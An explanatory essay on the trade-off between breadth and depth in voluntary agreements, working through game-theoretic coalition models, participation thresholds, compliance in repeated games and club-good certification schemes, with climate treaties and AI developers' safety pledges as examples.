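# Does asking less of each member bring more members into a voluntary agreement?

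## The problem: an agreement needs members, and members need a reason to join

A voluntary agreement commits its members to do something they might not otherwise do, and lets everyone else stay out. Climate treaties work this way because no world government can make a state sign. Industry codes of conduct and AI companies' safety pledges are also voluntary. Whoever drafts such an agreement must decide how much to require of members. Requiring a lot may keep parties away, while requiring little may bring in nearly everyone but change very little. Economists and political scientists have studied this choice mainly for agreements that also benefit outsiders, because the temptation to stay out is strongest there.

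### Public goods and free-riding

Suppose ten households live on a street beside a river that floods. A wall along the bank would protect all of them, including any that refused to pay for it. Economists call such a benefit a public good. *Public Goods*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the usual definition, which is that one person's enjoyment takes nothing from anyone else's and nobody can shut others out. The wall meets both conditions, because keeping one cellar dry does not make the others wetter, and the builders cannot let the river into only the house whose owner declined to contribute.

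Suppose that every €1,000 spent on the wall saves each of the ten households €300 in expected flood damage. The street as a whole then saves €3,000 for each €1,000 spent, and if all ten households pay €1,000, each comes out €2,000 ahead. But a household's own €1,000 saves it only €300. If it refuses to pay while the other nine pay, it comes out €2,700 ahead, more than the €2,000 it would have gained by paying.

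Free-riding means enjoying a public good while leaving others to provide it. According to Cullity's *The Free Rider Problem*, people are tempted to free-ride when the benefit to each person depends mainly on what the others contribute, contributing would probably lose each person more than it gains them, and one person's choice has little effect on what the rest do. If all ten households reason this way, nobody builds the wall. Cullity notes that the street then has a free rider problem but no free riders, because there is no wall to benefit from.

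The last of those conditions does not always hold, and agreements depend on the cases where it does not. Cullity quotes a passage from David Hume's *Treatise* of 1739–40 about two neighbours who share a meadow that needs draining. They can easily agree to drain it, because each sees that the project will fail if he doesn't do his part. Hume thought a thousand people could not manage it, because each would look for a pretext to leave the trouble and expense to the others.

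A partial agreement can put some of the ten households back in the position of Hume's two neighbours. Those who join form a coalition and are called members; those who stay out are outsiders. The required contribution is what the agreement obliges each member to do or pay. Suppose four households sign and contribute €1,000 each. Each member receives €1,200 of protection and so gains €200. If one dropped out, the other three would each be paying €1,000 for €900 of protection, and they would sensibly call off the work. Each of the four therefore has a reason to stay, because the others would not go ahead without it. A fifth household has no such reason, because the wall will be built anyway and joining would cost it €1,000 for another €300 of protection. Each of the six outsiders gains €1,200, six times as much as a member.

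Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, face a comparable decision over safety testing. If thorough testing lowers the risk of an accident that would harm everyone, each developer pays for its own tests but shares the benefit with its rivals. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, considered how well the idea of a public good fits the problems that advanced AI raises. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argued that joint testing, shared information and pooled resources could reduce catastrophic risks, but that commercial pressure pushes developers towards a race to the bottom. Felstead also noted that competitors who cooperate may attract antitrust scrutiny even when their cooperation does good, an obstacle that the neighbours do not face.

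A household that pays for the wall is not competing with the neighbour that doesn't, but a developer that spends three months on tests may lose customers to a rival that spends none. Staying out can therefore bring a developer a competitive gain on top of what it saves. Rivalry may also help, though. *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, from UChicago News, describes a model of a race in which firms may prefer a slower and safer pace but find it hard to slow down alone. In the model, if one firm could convincingly commit to caution, its competitors should slow down too. One household's payment, by contrast, gives the next no new reason to pay unless an agreement makes each payment depend on the other.

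### Joining, requirement and compliance

People discussing whether an agreement "works" tend to conflate three decisions: a party decides whether to join, the negotiators decide what members must do, and each member then decides whether to do it. The number of signatures shows only how many parties joined.

Harstad (2024), in *On International Cooperation*, concludes that compliance can be harder to secure than participation. A state decides whether to join at the outset, but it decides whether to comply every day. The consequences of backing out also differ. If a household refuses to sign, the others know before the work begins and can scale down their plans, but if it signs and then fails to pay, it keeps benefiting from the others' money until they notice.

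The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that limited the emissions of industrialised countries, ran into trouble with all three decisions. Hovi, Skodvin and Aakre (2013), in *Can Climate Change Negotiations Succeed?*, list the ways in which countries free-rode on it. The United States did not ratify, and Canada ratified but withdrew in 2011. Russia, Ukraine and Belarus took part with lenient limits, and China and India with none. Canada had trouble complying long before it withdrew. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, put its 2005 emissions at 30 per cent above its target. Yet a membership list from 2008 would have shown only the American absence, because Canada, Russia and China were all parties.

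One country's decision can also affect another's. After the United States announced that it would not ratify the treaty, Canada and Japan worried that industry would shift to countries without limits. Barrett recounts that they made their own ratification conditional on generous credit for carbon "sinks" such as forests. Granting this credit kept both countries in the treaty but reduced its effect.

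### Why headcount does not measure success

Breadth is the number of parties that join. Depth is how far the agreement moves each member beyond what it would do anyway. This definition of depth comes from Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* It is hard to apply because nobody can observe what members would have done without the agreement. Downs and his co-authors suggest using conditions at signing as the baseline, or projecting the earlier trend forward, though they admit that either estimate is crude. But without some baseline, nobody can tell whether a requirement is demanding or just matches what the members already intended to do.

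Suppose each household on the street would spend €200 on sandbags for its own front door, whatever the neighbours did. The table compares three agreements. All the figures are invented, including the numbers of members. In each agreement, every member pays in full.

| Agreement | Members (of 10) | Required contribution | Extra from each member | Extra in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow and deep | 4 | €1,200 | €1,000 | €4,000 |
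| Broad and shallow | 9 | €500 | €300 | €2,700 |
| Universal, no depth | 10 | €200 | €0 | €0 |

The extra protection depends on the number of members multiplied by the extra effort of each. The broad agreement has more than twice as many members as the narrow one but supplies about a third less extra protection. Comparing total required contributions would hide most of this gap, because the totals are €4,800 for the narrow agreement and €4,500 for the broad one. With nine members, the broad agreement would supply more than the narrow one if it required more than about €645 from each. An agreement that halves the extra effort of each member must double its membership to supply as much as before.

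The United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change, the 1992 treaty that preceded Kyoto, closely resembles the bottom row. Barrett points out that almost every country was a party to it; in 2008 the exceptions were Andorra, the Holy See, Iraq and Somalia. Compliance was perfect, but the convention did not require its parties to reduce their emissions.

An agreement that supplies more protection can leave each member with a smaller gain. If each extra euro still brings every household 30 cents of protection, the deep agreement is worth €8,000 to the street after costs and the shallow one €5,400. But each member gains €200 from the deep agreement and €510 from the shallow one. The households deciding whether to sign may therefore prefer the shallow agreement, although it protects the street less.

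The deep agreement falls behind the shallow one if two of its four members default, because its extra contributions then drop to €2,000. Default is a serious possibility, since deeper requirements make cheating more tempting. Downs and his co-authors give an example in which two countries with tariffs of 100 per cent agree to cut them. A cut of 5 per cent holds if each side would answer a violation with two periods of punishment. The deepest cut they can sustain is about 37 per cent, which requires the threat of permanent punishment.

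Multiplying members by effort also assumes that the members are alike. Hovi and colleagues observe that, for climate, the number of participating countries matters less than their share of emissions. The G20 countries account for roughly 80 per cent of the world total, while Norway could eliminate its emissions and lower the total by about 0.15 per cent. Likewise, a safety agreement among dozens of small AI firms could leave most of the risk in place if the frontier developers stayed out.

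Members also need not all do the same amount. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, showed that for a broad class of problems, the conflict between breadth and depth follows from assuming that all members set their policies at the same level. If richer households on the street may pay more and poorer ones less, the neighbours need not set the requirement to suit the most reluctant household. Many agreements do impose one standard on everyone, and for these the central choice is still how high to set it.

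### The claim and the evidence

*On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* (Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm, 2010) reports the first laboratory test of the intuitive claim that an agreement will attract more members if it requires less of each. Halving the requirement brought in no additional members.

Evidence on the disagreement comes from several kinds of work, but much of it comes from mathematical models, partly because there are so few real cases. Harstad counts only two global climate agreements, Kyoto and the Paris Agreement of 2015, which are too few to settle much. A model isolates one or two mechanisms and works out what parties with stated interests would do. Harstad grants that this simplicity makes a model inaccurate, but values it because it allows clear thinking. A model cannot establish whether real parties have those interests or reason that way about them.

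Experiments can test that. A researcher randomly assigns people to agreements that differ only in what they require, so a consistent difference in membership must come from the requirement. However, the players are often students with a few euros at stake, and they don't answer to voters or shareholders. Simulations replace people with computer programs and can follow interactions too long or complicated to work out with algebra. Although the researcher chooses the rules, simulations can show that a pattern is possible under them and how easily it disappears when they change.

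Field records cover real agreements, whose parties had something to lose by signing. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues, in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, used data on more than 200 global environmental treaties, and they consider the common belief that shallower treaties attract more countries too simple. Such records are hard to interpret because negotiators choose the terms with likely members in mind. Downs and his co-authors illustrate this with a school board member who attends fifteen concerts in each of two districts, one of which has cut its orchestras' rehearsals by 75 per cent. The orchestras in both districts make equally few mistakes, so she decides that rehearsals are useless. She overlooks the likelihood that the under-rehearsed orchestras chose easier music. In the same way, high membership or good compliance across many treaties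 may reflect easy terms, and the data leave out the problems on which negotiators never reached a treaty.

Case studies examine fewer agreements in more detail. They can trace what the drafters first proposed, which party objected, what the final text required and what each member did afterwards, but they make it much harder to establish what caused what. Kyoto bound 37 countries to emission limits, while Paris has 195 signatories that set their own targets, but the lighter requirement may not be the only reason more countries joined. Kyoto's limits were legally binding and the Paris targets are not, and in the eighteen years between the two treaties several developing countries had become large economies whose participation mattered far more. The AI safety pledges present the same difficulty on a smaller scale, with only a handful of companies and a few years of conduct to examine.

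## What coalition models predict when the requirement falls

The case for asking less of each member rests on a family of game-theoretic models. The one that Dannenberg and colleagues took into the laboratory is simple enough to work through by hand. Ten players each decide how many units to contribute to a public good. Every unit, whoever contributes it, is worth 10 points to each of the ten. Contributing costs the square of the amount, so 5 units cost 25 points, 10 units cost 100 and 20 units cost 400. A player's payoff is therefore

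payoff = 10 × (total contributions) − (own contribution)²

In the flood wall example, a household acting alone would contribute nothing. Here, everyone contributes something even without an agreement, because the first few units take fewer points from a player than they add. A player who already contributes q units loses about 2q points by contributing one more and gains 10, however many units the others contribute. A player who considers only its own payoff therefore stops at 5 units, where the loss equals the gain. If everyone contributes 5, the total is 50 and each player receives 500 − 25 = 475 points.

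If the ten players chose the level that was best for the group, they would count the full 100 points that each unit brings to all of them. Each would raise their contribution to 50, where 2q equals 100. The total would be 500, and each player would receive 2,500 points, more than five times as much as before.

### Why a fully ambitious coalition stops at three

When k of the players form a coalition, its members contribute whatever maximises their joint payoff. Each unit is worth 10k points to the members combined, so each member contributes 5k units, while each outsider still contributes 5. The required contribution therefore rises with membership, from 10 units in a coalition of two to 15 in a coalition of three and 50 if everybody joins.

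A member who is thinking of leaving has to guess what the others will do. The usual assumption is that they stay together and recalculate, each dropping from 5k to 5(k − 1), while the leaver drops from 5k to 5. Together, these cuts lower total contributions by 10(k − 1) units, so the leaver loses 100(k − 1) points. But it now gives up only 25 points for its own contribution instead of 25k², which saves it 25(k − 1)(k + 1) points. Dividing both amounts by 25(k − 1) gives a loss of 4 and a saving of k + 1. A member therefore gains by leaving whenever k + 1 is greater than 4, so no coalition of more than three is stable.

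In a coalition of three, each member contributes 15 and receives 575 points. A member that left would also receive 575, but Dannenberg and colleagues assume that players join when the two payoffs are equal. In a coalition of four, each member contributes 20 and receives 700 points, but a member that left would receive 775 as an outsider to the remaining coalition of three.

*Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026) traces this test of stability to a 1983 study of price cartels by Claude d'Aspremont and co-authors. Michael Hoel applied the idea to environmental treaties in 1992, as did Carlo Carraro and Domenico Siniscalco in 1993. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) concluded from two different models that such agreements improve little on no cooperation when many countries share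 the resource. Most of this literature predicts coalitions of two or three members, and some variants allow four.

Harstad shows that the coalition's size doesn't depend on the value of the public good or the cost of contributing, because whatever makes others' contributions more valuable also leads the coalition to demand more. Its size doesn't depend on the number of players either, so it secures a smaller share of the possible gain from cooperation in larger groups. Karp and Simon (2012), in *Participation Games and international environmental agreements*, calculate that a coalition of three among N players secures 12(N − 2) / [N(N − 1)²] of that gain. This share is 12 per cent for ten players and about 0.03 per cent for 190, roughly the number of countries in the world.

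### Asking for a share of the optimum

Several environmental treaties have far more than three members, and Finus (2004), in *Modesty Pays*, set out to explain how. He doubted the assumption that members always do what is jointly best for them, because real treaties seldom work that way. The Helsinki Protocol on sulphur, for example, called for the same 30 per cent cut from every party, although the cost of cutting differed from country to country. Finus therefore let members take account of only a fraction α, called the internalisation ratio, of the benefit they bring one another. *Modesty may pay!* (Finus and Maus, 2008), the journal article that later work usually cites, developed the idea.

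In the ten-player model the requirement becomes 5αk. With α at 0.5, members contribute half of what would be jointly best for a coalition of their size. The stability test works as before. When one member leaves, total contributions fall by 5α(2k − 1) − 5 units, and the leaver loses ten times that in points. It saves 25α²k² − 25. Staying is at least as good as leaving if

α²k² − 4αk + 2α + 1 ≤ 0

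and solving this for k gives the largest stable coalition as the largest whole number that satisfies

k ≤ (2 + √(3 − 2α)) / α

At α = 1 the right-hand side is 3. At α = 0.5 it is 6.8, so six players join. The table shows the outcomes for these and three other values of α, with payoffs rounded to the nearest point.

| Internalisation ratio (α) | Members | Contribution per member | Total contributions | Member's payoff | Outsider's payoff |
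|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 15 | 80 | 575 | 775 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 15 | 90 | 675 | 875 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 15 | 110 | 875 | 1,075 |
| 0.35 | 10 | 17.5 | 175 | 1,444 | none left |
| 0.2 | 10 | 10 | 100 | 900 | none left |

Halving the ratio doubles the membership, and each member still contributes 15. Three players who would have contributed 5 each as outsiders now contribute 15 each, so the total rises from 80 to 110 and the average from 8 to 11. Dannenberg and colleagues write that the total stays the same and that the gain comes from spreading the effort over more players. That is a slip, since their own formulas give the higher total. The theory they went on to test therefore predicts a larger supply of the public good as well as a fairer division of the work.

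Once everyone has joined, asking for less only reduces what each member contributes. In the table, membership becomes complete when the ratio is just below 0.35. At a ratio of 0.1, all ten would be members and each would contribute 5, the same as with no agreement. Finus likewise concludes that the ratio for emissions should be lowered only until participation reaches its maximum. Even at the best ratio, each player gets well below the 2,500 points that full cooperation would bring.

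His proofs are narrower than the title of the later article might suggest. He shows for a broad class of benefit functions that membership does not fall as the ratio drops from 1 to 0.75, but he shows for only two particular functions that emissions fall and welfare rises all the way to maximum participation. In this model, a small concession from full ambition also attracts no new members, though a large one might attract everyone. Suppose three players with a fully ambitious agreement offer to relax it to 0.75 to attract a fourth. An outsider currently receives 775 points and would receive 675 as a member of the new coalition, so it has no reason to accept. Finus calculates that former outsiders come out ahead only once the ratio falls to about 0.65, where five can join.

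Harstad gets a similar result by discounting only the benefit that a member brings to the others, which he gives a weight of w. The largest stable coalition then has 1 + 2/w members. A weight of one half gives five members, compared with six in Finus's version, because Finus also discounts the member's own benefit. In Harstad's version, a member of the largest stable coalition contributes 10 units more than it would alone, whatever the value of w, because the larger membership exactly makes up for the lower ambition (ignoring the need for a whole number of members).

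He also explains why the weight might be below 1. Under the Paris Agreement, each country proposes its own target. A country that is unsure whether the others will accept or ratify the deal may offer slightly more than it otherwise would, to lower the risk of a collapse. If every country does this, the agreement becomes more valuable, and each has reason to raise its target further to protect it, but the targets still end up below the joint optimum. Harstad thinks this fits the move from Kyoto to Paris. He adds that a lower weight is worthwhile only if many important parties are left to attract and few would have joined on any terms. EU states, for instance, cannot easily opt out of a treaty that the rest of the Union has joined, so relaxing the terms for them gives up effort they would have supplied.

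Spycher and Winkler (2022), in *Strategic delegation in the formation of modest international environmental agreements*, show that modest terms can fail to attract more members when governments appoint officials to carry them out. Suppose a country first joins and then chooses the official who will set its emissions. The agreement requires members to take account of half the damage their emissions do to one another, as these officials judge it. Each member then has a reason to appoint someone who cares about the environment twice as much as it does, because the other members will give more weight to its damage. When every member does this, the doubled concern cancels out the halved requirement, so the agreement is as deep as one with full terms and attracts as few members. But if the officials are appointed beforehand and also decide whether to join, sufficiently modest terms bring every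 country in, and the officials' greater concern raises the actual effort to the level that those who appointed them consider best.

### Why a lower fixed figure attracts nobody

In all these models, a formula sets the requirement, which rises with each new member. Many agreements instead set a requirement, such as a 30 per cent cut, that stays the same whether five countries sign or fifty. What would the ten players do if the agreement required x units from each member, where x is above 5 and does not depend on the number of members?

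A player that joins raises its contribution from 5 to x. Nobody else changes anything, so the total rises by x − 5 and the player gains 10(x − 5) points. Its cost rises by x² − 25, which equals (x − 5)(x + 5). Subtracting the cost from the gain leaves

(x − 5)(10 − x − 5) = −(x − 5)²

A player loses points by joining whenever the requirement, x, is above 5. The loss is 100 points if x is 15, 25 points if it is 10, and 1 point if it is 6. Lowering the requirement shrinks the loss but never turns it into a gain, so self-interested players stay out of any agreement that requires more than 5. They would gladly sign one that requires exactly 5, but it would change nothing.

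Under the formula, players join because the other members raise their contributions in response. Karp and Simon show this by splitting the decision to join into two steps. In the first, the newcomer raises its contribution to the existing members' level while theirs stays the same. This is equivalent to joining under a fixed requirement, and the newcomer always loses by it. In the second, all members, including the newcomer, raise their contributions to the level appropriate to the coalition's new size. The newcomer gains from this step and joins if the gain covers the loss.

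With full internalisation, a newcomer always gains 25 points when all members raise their contributions together, whatever the size of the coalition. But the kth member first loses 25(k − 2)² points by catching up with the existing members. This loss is 25 points for the third member, which cancels the gain, 100 for the fourth and 400 for the sixth. With α at 0.5, the sixth member catches up to only 12.5 units and loses 56 points, then gains 81 from the joint increase to 15 units. Modest terms reduce how much the newcomer has to catch up. They also increase the gain from the joint increase, because members who contribute less than they would jointly like benefit more from moving up together. The seventh member would lose 100 points and gain 94, so the coalition stops at six.

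This way of dividing the problem also shows where the limit of three comes from. Karp and Simon prove that the limit holds whenever benefits rise in proportion to total contributions and the cost of an additional unit climbs at a steady or increasing rate. If that cost levels off beyond some point, the joint increase can be very large and a coalition of any size may be stable. In their example, countries that burn coal for electricity can cut some of their emissions by switching to gas and the rest by switching to solar power, and a coalition makes the more expensive switch only when it has enough members to justify it. The member whose arrival triggers the switch from gas to solar therefore causes a very large cut in emissions. Karp and Simon acknowledge that whether this is enough to make it join is sensitive to the costs. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Co-operation*, likewise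 found no universal limit in a version of the game with linear payoffs, where full cooperation can be unsustainable among three countries for some problems and sustainable among 200 for others.

An agreement with a fixed requirement must therefore give members another reason to join. It can offer a benefit that outsiders cannot share, such as a trusted label or access to a market. Or its drafters can specify in the text how the other members will respond when one joins or leaves.

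### Making one signature decide the outcome

Suppose the agreement requires 15 units from each member but has a participation threshold, so that it binds nobody until six have joined. If five players have already joined, the sixth decides whether the agreement takes effect. By joining, it raises six contributions from 5 to 15. It gains 600 points from the 60 additional units and loses 200 by raising its own contribution, for a net gain of 400. A seventh player would raise only its own contribution and would lose 100 points by joining, as it would under the fixed requirement without a threshold. Six players therefore join and four stay out, the same result that the formula produced with α at 0.5.

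Here the number in the clause determines the membership, and the requirement hardly matters. With a threshold of six, a pivotal player gains from joining at any requirement between 5 and 55. Cutting the requirement from 15 to 10 reduces that player's gain from 400 points to 225 and does not bring in a seventh member, because the seventh would still lose 25 points by joining. Drafters who want more members should raise the threshold. With a threshold of ten and a requirement of 50, every player is pivotal and gets 2,500 points by joining or 475 by staying out.

 

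In 2009 the economists Anke Gerber and Philipp Wichardt proposed a version of this all-or-nothing rule that uses deposits. Every country pays a deposit into a fund and gets it back only if it then does its share. If any country fails to pay in, the others get their money back immediately and the arrangement ends.

Finus observes that almost all past environmental treaties contain a minimum participation clause, though seldom one that requires everyone to join. Gersbach, Hummel and Winkler (2021), in *Long-Term Climate Treaties with a Refunding Club*, doubt that a clause requiring everyone is credible. If nine of ten players join and the tenth refuses, the treaty should lapse, leaving everyone with 475. But the nine could drop the clause and form a coalition anyway, contributing 45 each and receiving 2,075. The tenth player would then contribute 5 and receive 4,075, compared with 2,500 if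 it joined, so it will refuse if it expects the nine to go ahead. Gersbach and colleagues point to the announced American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement, after which nearly all the remaining countries declared that they would stick to it.

When the threshold is lowered to six, members receive 875 points and outsiders 1,075, so every player would prefer to be among the four who stay out. And if a player expects only two or three others to sign, its own signature has no effect, so the agreement may never start.

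In Barrett's *Consensus Treaties* (2002), negotiators choose the level of the public good that gives all countries together the highest payoff, subject to every country taking part. Barrett finds that countries will often do better with such a broad but shallow treaty than with a narrow but deep one, although he has to relax the usual standard of rationality somewhat to reach this result. The ten-player model illustrates the trade-off even under the ordinary stability test. The most that a treaty can require while keeping all ten players in is about 17.5 units each, roughly a third of the ideal 50, provided that the other nine would cut back to 15.75 if one left. Every player still receives 1,444 points, more than either the members or the outsiders receive when three cooperate fully.

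### Players who look further ahead

The stability test assumes that a member who leaves expects nobody else to follow. Grabisch and colleagues contrast this with game theorists in another tradition, who assume that a single departure destroys the agreement and therefore find that everyone can cooperate. Farsighted stability lies between the two, because it assumes that a member thinking of leaving considers who would remain once the departures stopped.

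Under full internalisation, if players can leave the coalition but not rejoin it, a coalition of three is stable and one of four is not. In a coalition of five, each member contributes 25 and receives 875 points. A short-sighted member would leave, expecting 1,075 as an outsider to a coalition of four. A farsighted member stays, because it realises that the coalition of four would lose another member and shrink to three, leaving it with 775. Five is therefore stable when members are farsighted. Six is not, because a member can leave and count on the other five to remain, and seven is not stable either. Eight is stable, because each member receives 1,700, and anyone who left would end up with 1,475 once the coalition had shrunk to five.

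The sequence of stable sizes continues with 13 and 20 if there are enough players. Harstad takes these figures from *Coalitional Power and Public Goods* (Ray and Vohra, 2001), which studies groups able to write binding agreements. In the ten-player case, two players would leave a coalition of everyone, and the other eight would stay and contribute 40 units each. Total contributions would be 330, three times the total under modest terms at α = 0.5, with no reduction in what the agreement requires. This result depends on players believing in a chain of departures that never takes place.

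Harstad describes another deterrent to leaving a climate coalition. If a country leaves, the remaining members may sign only a short agreement in the hope that it will return. Short agreements discourage investment in clean technology, because a country that has already invested can expect tougher demands in the next round. The lower investment also hurts the country that left, and that prospect may be enough to hold together a coalition of far more than three countries. Grabisch and colleagues consider a more direct deterrent, a charge for leaving, and find in their worked example that it can enlarge the stable coalition.

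### What members will keep to

These predictions assume that members contribute what the agreement requires. Spycher and Winkler consider this assumption a weakness of the models, especially when the terms are modest. Full internalisation can be defended as the bargain members would reach among themselves. It is harder to explain why they would agree on exactly half of it and then comply, when each would gain by contributing 5 while the others kept to the agreement.

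Repetition supplies one answer. Suppose m members meet in round after round, and each is supposed to contribute e units beyond the 5 it would contribute anyway. If anybody falls short, all go back to 5 for good. A member who complies gains 10(m − 1)e points a round from the others' extra effort, and its own extra effort costs it e² after allowing for the benefit to itself. A cheat collects the 10(m − 1)e once, without the cost, and nothing afterwards. Let δ be the value today of a point received in the next round, so that a patient player has a δ close to 1. Harstad's condition for compliance then becomes

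e ≤ 10δ(m − 1)

The jointly best extra contribution is 5(m − 1), but members will keep contributing that much only if δ is at least one half. If δ is 0.4, ten members can sustain 36 extra units each, compared with the ideal 45. With Harstad's weight w on the others' benefits, the condition for compliance is that w is at most 2δ. Members too impatient to honour an ambitious agreement may therefore honour a modest one, which is a reason to ask less even if doing so attracts no new members.

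Here, by contrast, a larger membership makes it easier to comply with a given requirement, because a member that cheats has more to lose. The contribution that members can sustain is smaller if others notice violations only some of the time or punish them only briefly. The condition is optimistic, however, because it assumes that players will punish a single violation forever, at their own expense, when they could forgive it and start again. In his 1994 repeated game, Barrett allowed only punishments that players would not want to renegotiate, and he again concluded that agreements achieve little.

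Gersbach and colleagues propose a fund that countries pay into when they join, with annual refunds based on how much each has reduced its emissions. A country that slackens loses part of its refund, and one that leaves gets no further refunds. The refunds keep members compliant, while modest targets, as in Finus and Maus, get countries to join. In an illustration with twelve world regions, they estimate that the initial payments needed to keep every region in a modest agreement would be less than 0.5 per cent of world GDP.

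### When eager members prefer the shallow agreement

The models so far assume that all players are alike. Grabisch and colleagues cite work by Yuliya Pavlova and Aart de Zeeuw in which countries differ in both costs and benefits. Large coalitions can then be stable, but only if they include countries that contribute little to the common good, so the added members have little effect on emissions.

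Harstad's example with two types of country raises a different concern, which invented numbers can illustrate. Four eager parties are each willing to contribute 3 units beyond what they would do alone, and three reluctant parties will each contribute 1. Each unit is worth 1 point to every other party, and a party that contributes x units loses x²/2 points, net of its own benefit. If the eager four make a deep agreement among themselves, each gains 9 points from the other three and loses 4.5 by contributing, for a net gain of 4.5. If they lower the requirement to 1 unit and all seven join, each gains 6 points and loses 0.5, for a net gain of 5.5. The eager parties therefore prefer the broad agreement, although it reduces total contributions from 12 units to 7.

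The eager parties prefer the shallow agreement because it saves them 4 points in costs while they lose only 3 in benefits. The reluctant parties do much worse, getting 5.5 points inside the shallow agreement when they would have received 12 outside the deep one without contributing. Harstad assumes they are willing to join, but by the reasoning about fixed requirements they would need some further inducement. He also mentions a better design, in which each type contributes what it is willing to. If the four eager parties contribute 3 units each and the three reluctant ones contribute 1 each, the total is 15. Each eager party then receives 7.5 points and each reluctant one 13.5, so both types do better than under either uniform standard.

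## Club goods: when membership itself is worth having

A benefit that the group can keep from outsiders can make joining worthwhile, while a fixed requirement, however low, does not do so by itself. Economists call such a benefit a club good if one member's use of it does not use it up.

### Something to withhold

Buchanan (1965), in *An Economic Theory of Clubs*, asked how many people should share a good, using the example of a swimming pool too expensive for one person to buy alone. Suppose, with invented figures, that a pool costs €10,000 a year, and that each family values using it at €3,000, less €100 for every family in the club. With ten families, each pays €1,000, loses €1,000 to crowding and has a net benefit of €1,000. An eleventh family would cut each family's share of the cost by about €91 but add €100 of crowding, so the ten should close the membership.

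A pure public good doesn't get crowded, so another contributor would only lower the cost to the rest. Buchanan therefore concluded that any finite group sharing one is too small. The households building the flood wall would welcome another contributor, but unlike the pool club, they can't exclude people who don't pay.

*The Logic of Collective Action* (Olson, 1965) argues that large groups need some equivalent of a club's gate, because nobody notices whether any one member contributes. Olson pointed out that no major modern state has managed to support itself on voluntary contributions, despite its citizens' patriotism. Members of such a group are moved by a "selective incentive", a reward or punishment that depends on whether the individual contributes. He defined it as worth more to each person than that person's share of the cost.

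In the ten-player model of the previous section, a smaller incentive is enough to make a player join, because the player recovers part of the cost through its own share of the public good. Joining costs a player a net 100 points if the agreement requires a fixed 15 units, and 25 points if it requires 10. Suppose membership also brings a private benefit worth 10 points to one player, 20 to another, and so on up to 100 for the last. One player then joins at 15 units, eight at 10 units and all ten at 6 units. Their extra contributions total 10, 40 and 10 units respectively. A lower requirement now attracts more members, but the lowest produces no more extra contributions than the highest.

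This calculation assumes that the private benefit stays the same when the requirement falls. That may be true of a members' insurance scheme, but it is unlikely for the reputation that comes from membership.

### Reputation as the members' reward

Prakash and Potoski's *The Voluntary Environmentalists* (2006) applies club theory to programmes whose members promise to do more for the environment than the law requires. It studies ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management that nearly 50,000 facilities had adopted by then. A firm that joins such a programme spends money on reducing pollution, which benefits everyone. In return it earns goodwill from customers, suppliers and regulators, who can tell members from outsiders by the programme's name, which many firms can use at once. Unlike a swimming club, which exists to provide a pool and funds it through fees, such a programme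 exists to make the environment cleaner, and its members contribute mainly by doing what it requires.

A firm would find it harder to earn the same goodwill alone, because outsiders often cannot observe how it behaves, and it can abandon its own policy more easily than it can change a programme's rules. *Green Clubs* (Potoski and Prakash 2013), a later survey by the same two political scientists, adds that a programme's name becomes better known as more firms use it. This gives sponsors a reason to want many members, but only up to a point, because customers can't use the label to find the better firms once every firm in an industry carries it.

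Two sets of rules determine what the label is worth. The standards state what members must do, and may be strict or lenient. Enforcement consists of outside audits, published information and sanctions, and may be strong or weak. *The Voluntary Environmentalists* calls the enforcement rules "swords" and combines them with the standards to define four types of programme. A strict standard should earn more goodwill but costs more to meet, which discourages firms from joining. The book predicts that programmes with strong enforcement are the most likely to improve what members do. By this reasoning, a lenient standard that the sponsor enforces can achieve more than a strict one left unenforced.

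In *Government Clubs*, Coglianese and Nash describe the conflict between attracting members and upholding standards as inherent in all clubs. But lowering standards does not always attract members.

### How an agreement can ask too little

Consider a constructed example. A programme requires each member to supply s units of effort beyond what it would do anyway. The effort costs a firm s². Customers value the label in proportion to what it certifies, so it is worth 10s to the firm. Joining costs a further 16, however much or little the programme requires, because the firm must pay for an audit, disclose information and accept the legal exposure that comes with a public promise. Its gain from joining is

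gain = 10s − s² − 16

The gain is zero at s = 2 and s = 8 and positive in between, with a peak of 9 at s = 5. If the programme requires 9 units, the firm would lose 7 by joining, because the effort is too expensive. If it requires only 1 unit, the firm would also lose 7, because a label worth 10 doesn't cover the fixed cost of 16. If firms are refusing these easy terms and the sponsor makes them even easier, more firms will be put off.

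The label is not worth the same to every firm. A company that sells to the public probably gains more from it than one that makes parts for other manufacturers. If the label is worth v to a firm for each unit of required effort, joining pays when

v ≥ s + 16/s

The right-hand side is smallest at s = 4, where it equals 8, so a firm with v below 8 will not join on any terms. The table shows the results for ten firms with v = 7, 8, …, 16, assuming that firms join when they break even.

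| Required extra effort (s) | Lowest v at which joining pays | Members (of 10) | Total extra effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 | 13.3 | 3 | 36 |
| 8 | 10 | 7 | 56 |
| 4 | 8 | 9 | 36 |
| 2 | 10 | 7 | 14 |
| 1 | 17 | 0 | 0 |

Cutting the requirement from 12 to 8 brings in four firms and raises total effort. Cutting it to 4 brings in two more, but total effort falls because the others now do half as much. A further cut to 2 drives those two out again, leaving the same seven members as at 8, each doing a quarter as much. The label is worth only 8 or 9 a unit to the two firms that leave, and they drop out first whether the requirement is too high or too low.

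Relaxing a programme's requirement also hurts the firms that gain most from its label, because it admits firms with poorer performance and customers can no longer assume as much about any member. The firm with a v of 16 gains 48 when the requirement is 8 and only 32 when it is 4, even though its effort costs a quarter as much. The most eager firm would therefore rather keep the strict programme and leave the others outside, whereas in the coalition models the parties most eager for action sometimes preferred a shallow agreement.

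Some programmes offer several grades. LEED, a certification scheme for buildings, has four, from Certified to Platinum. Suppose the ten firms could choose between a basic label requiring 4 units and a higher one requiring 8, and that customers could tell them apart. Nine would join, compared with seven under a single requirement of 8. But the total would still be 56 units, because two of the original seven would move down to the basic label and cancel out what the newcomers add. (The firm with a v of 12 does equally well under either and is counted at the higher grade.)

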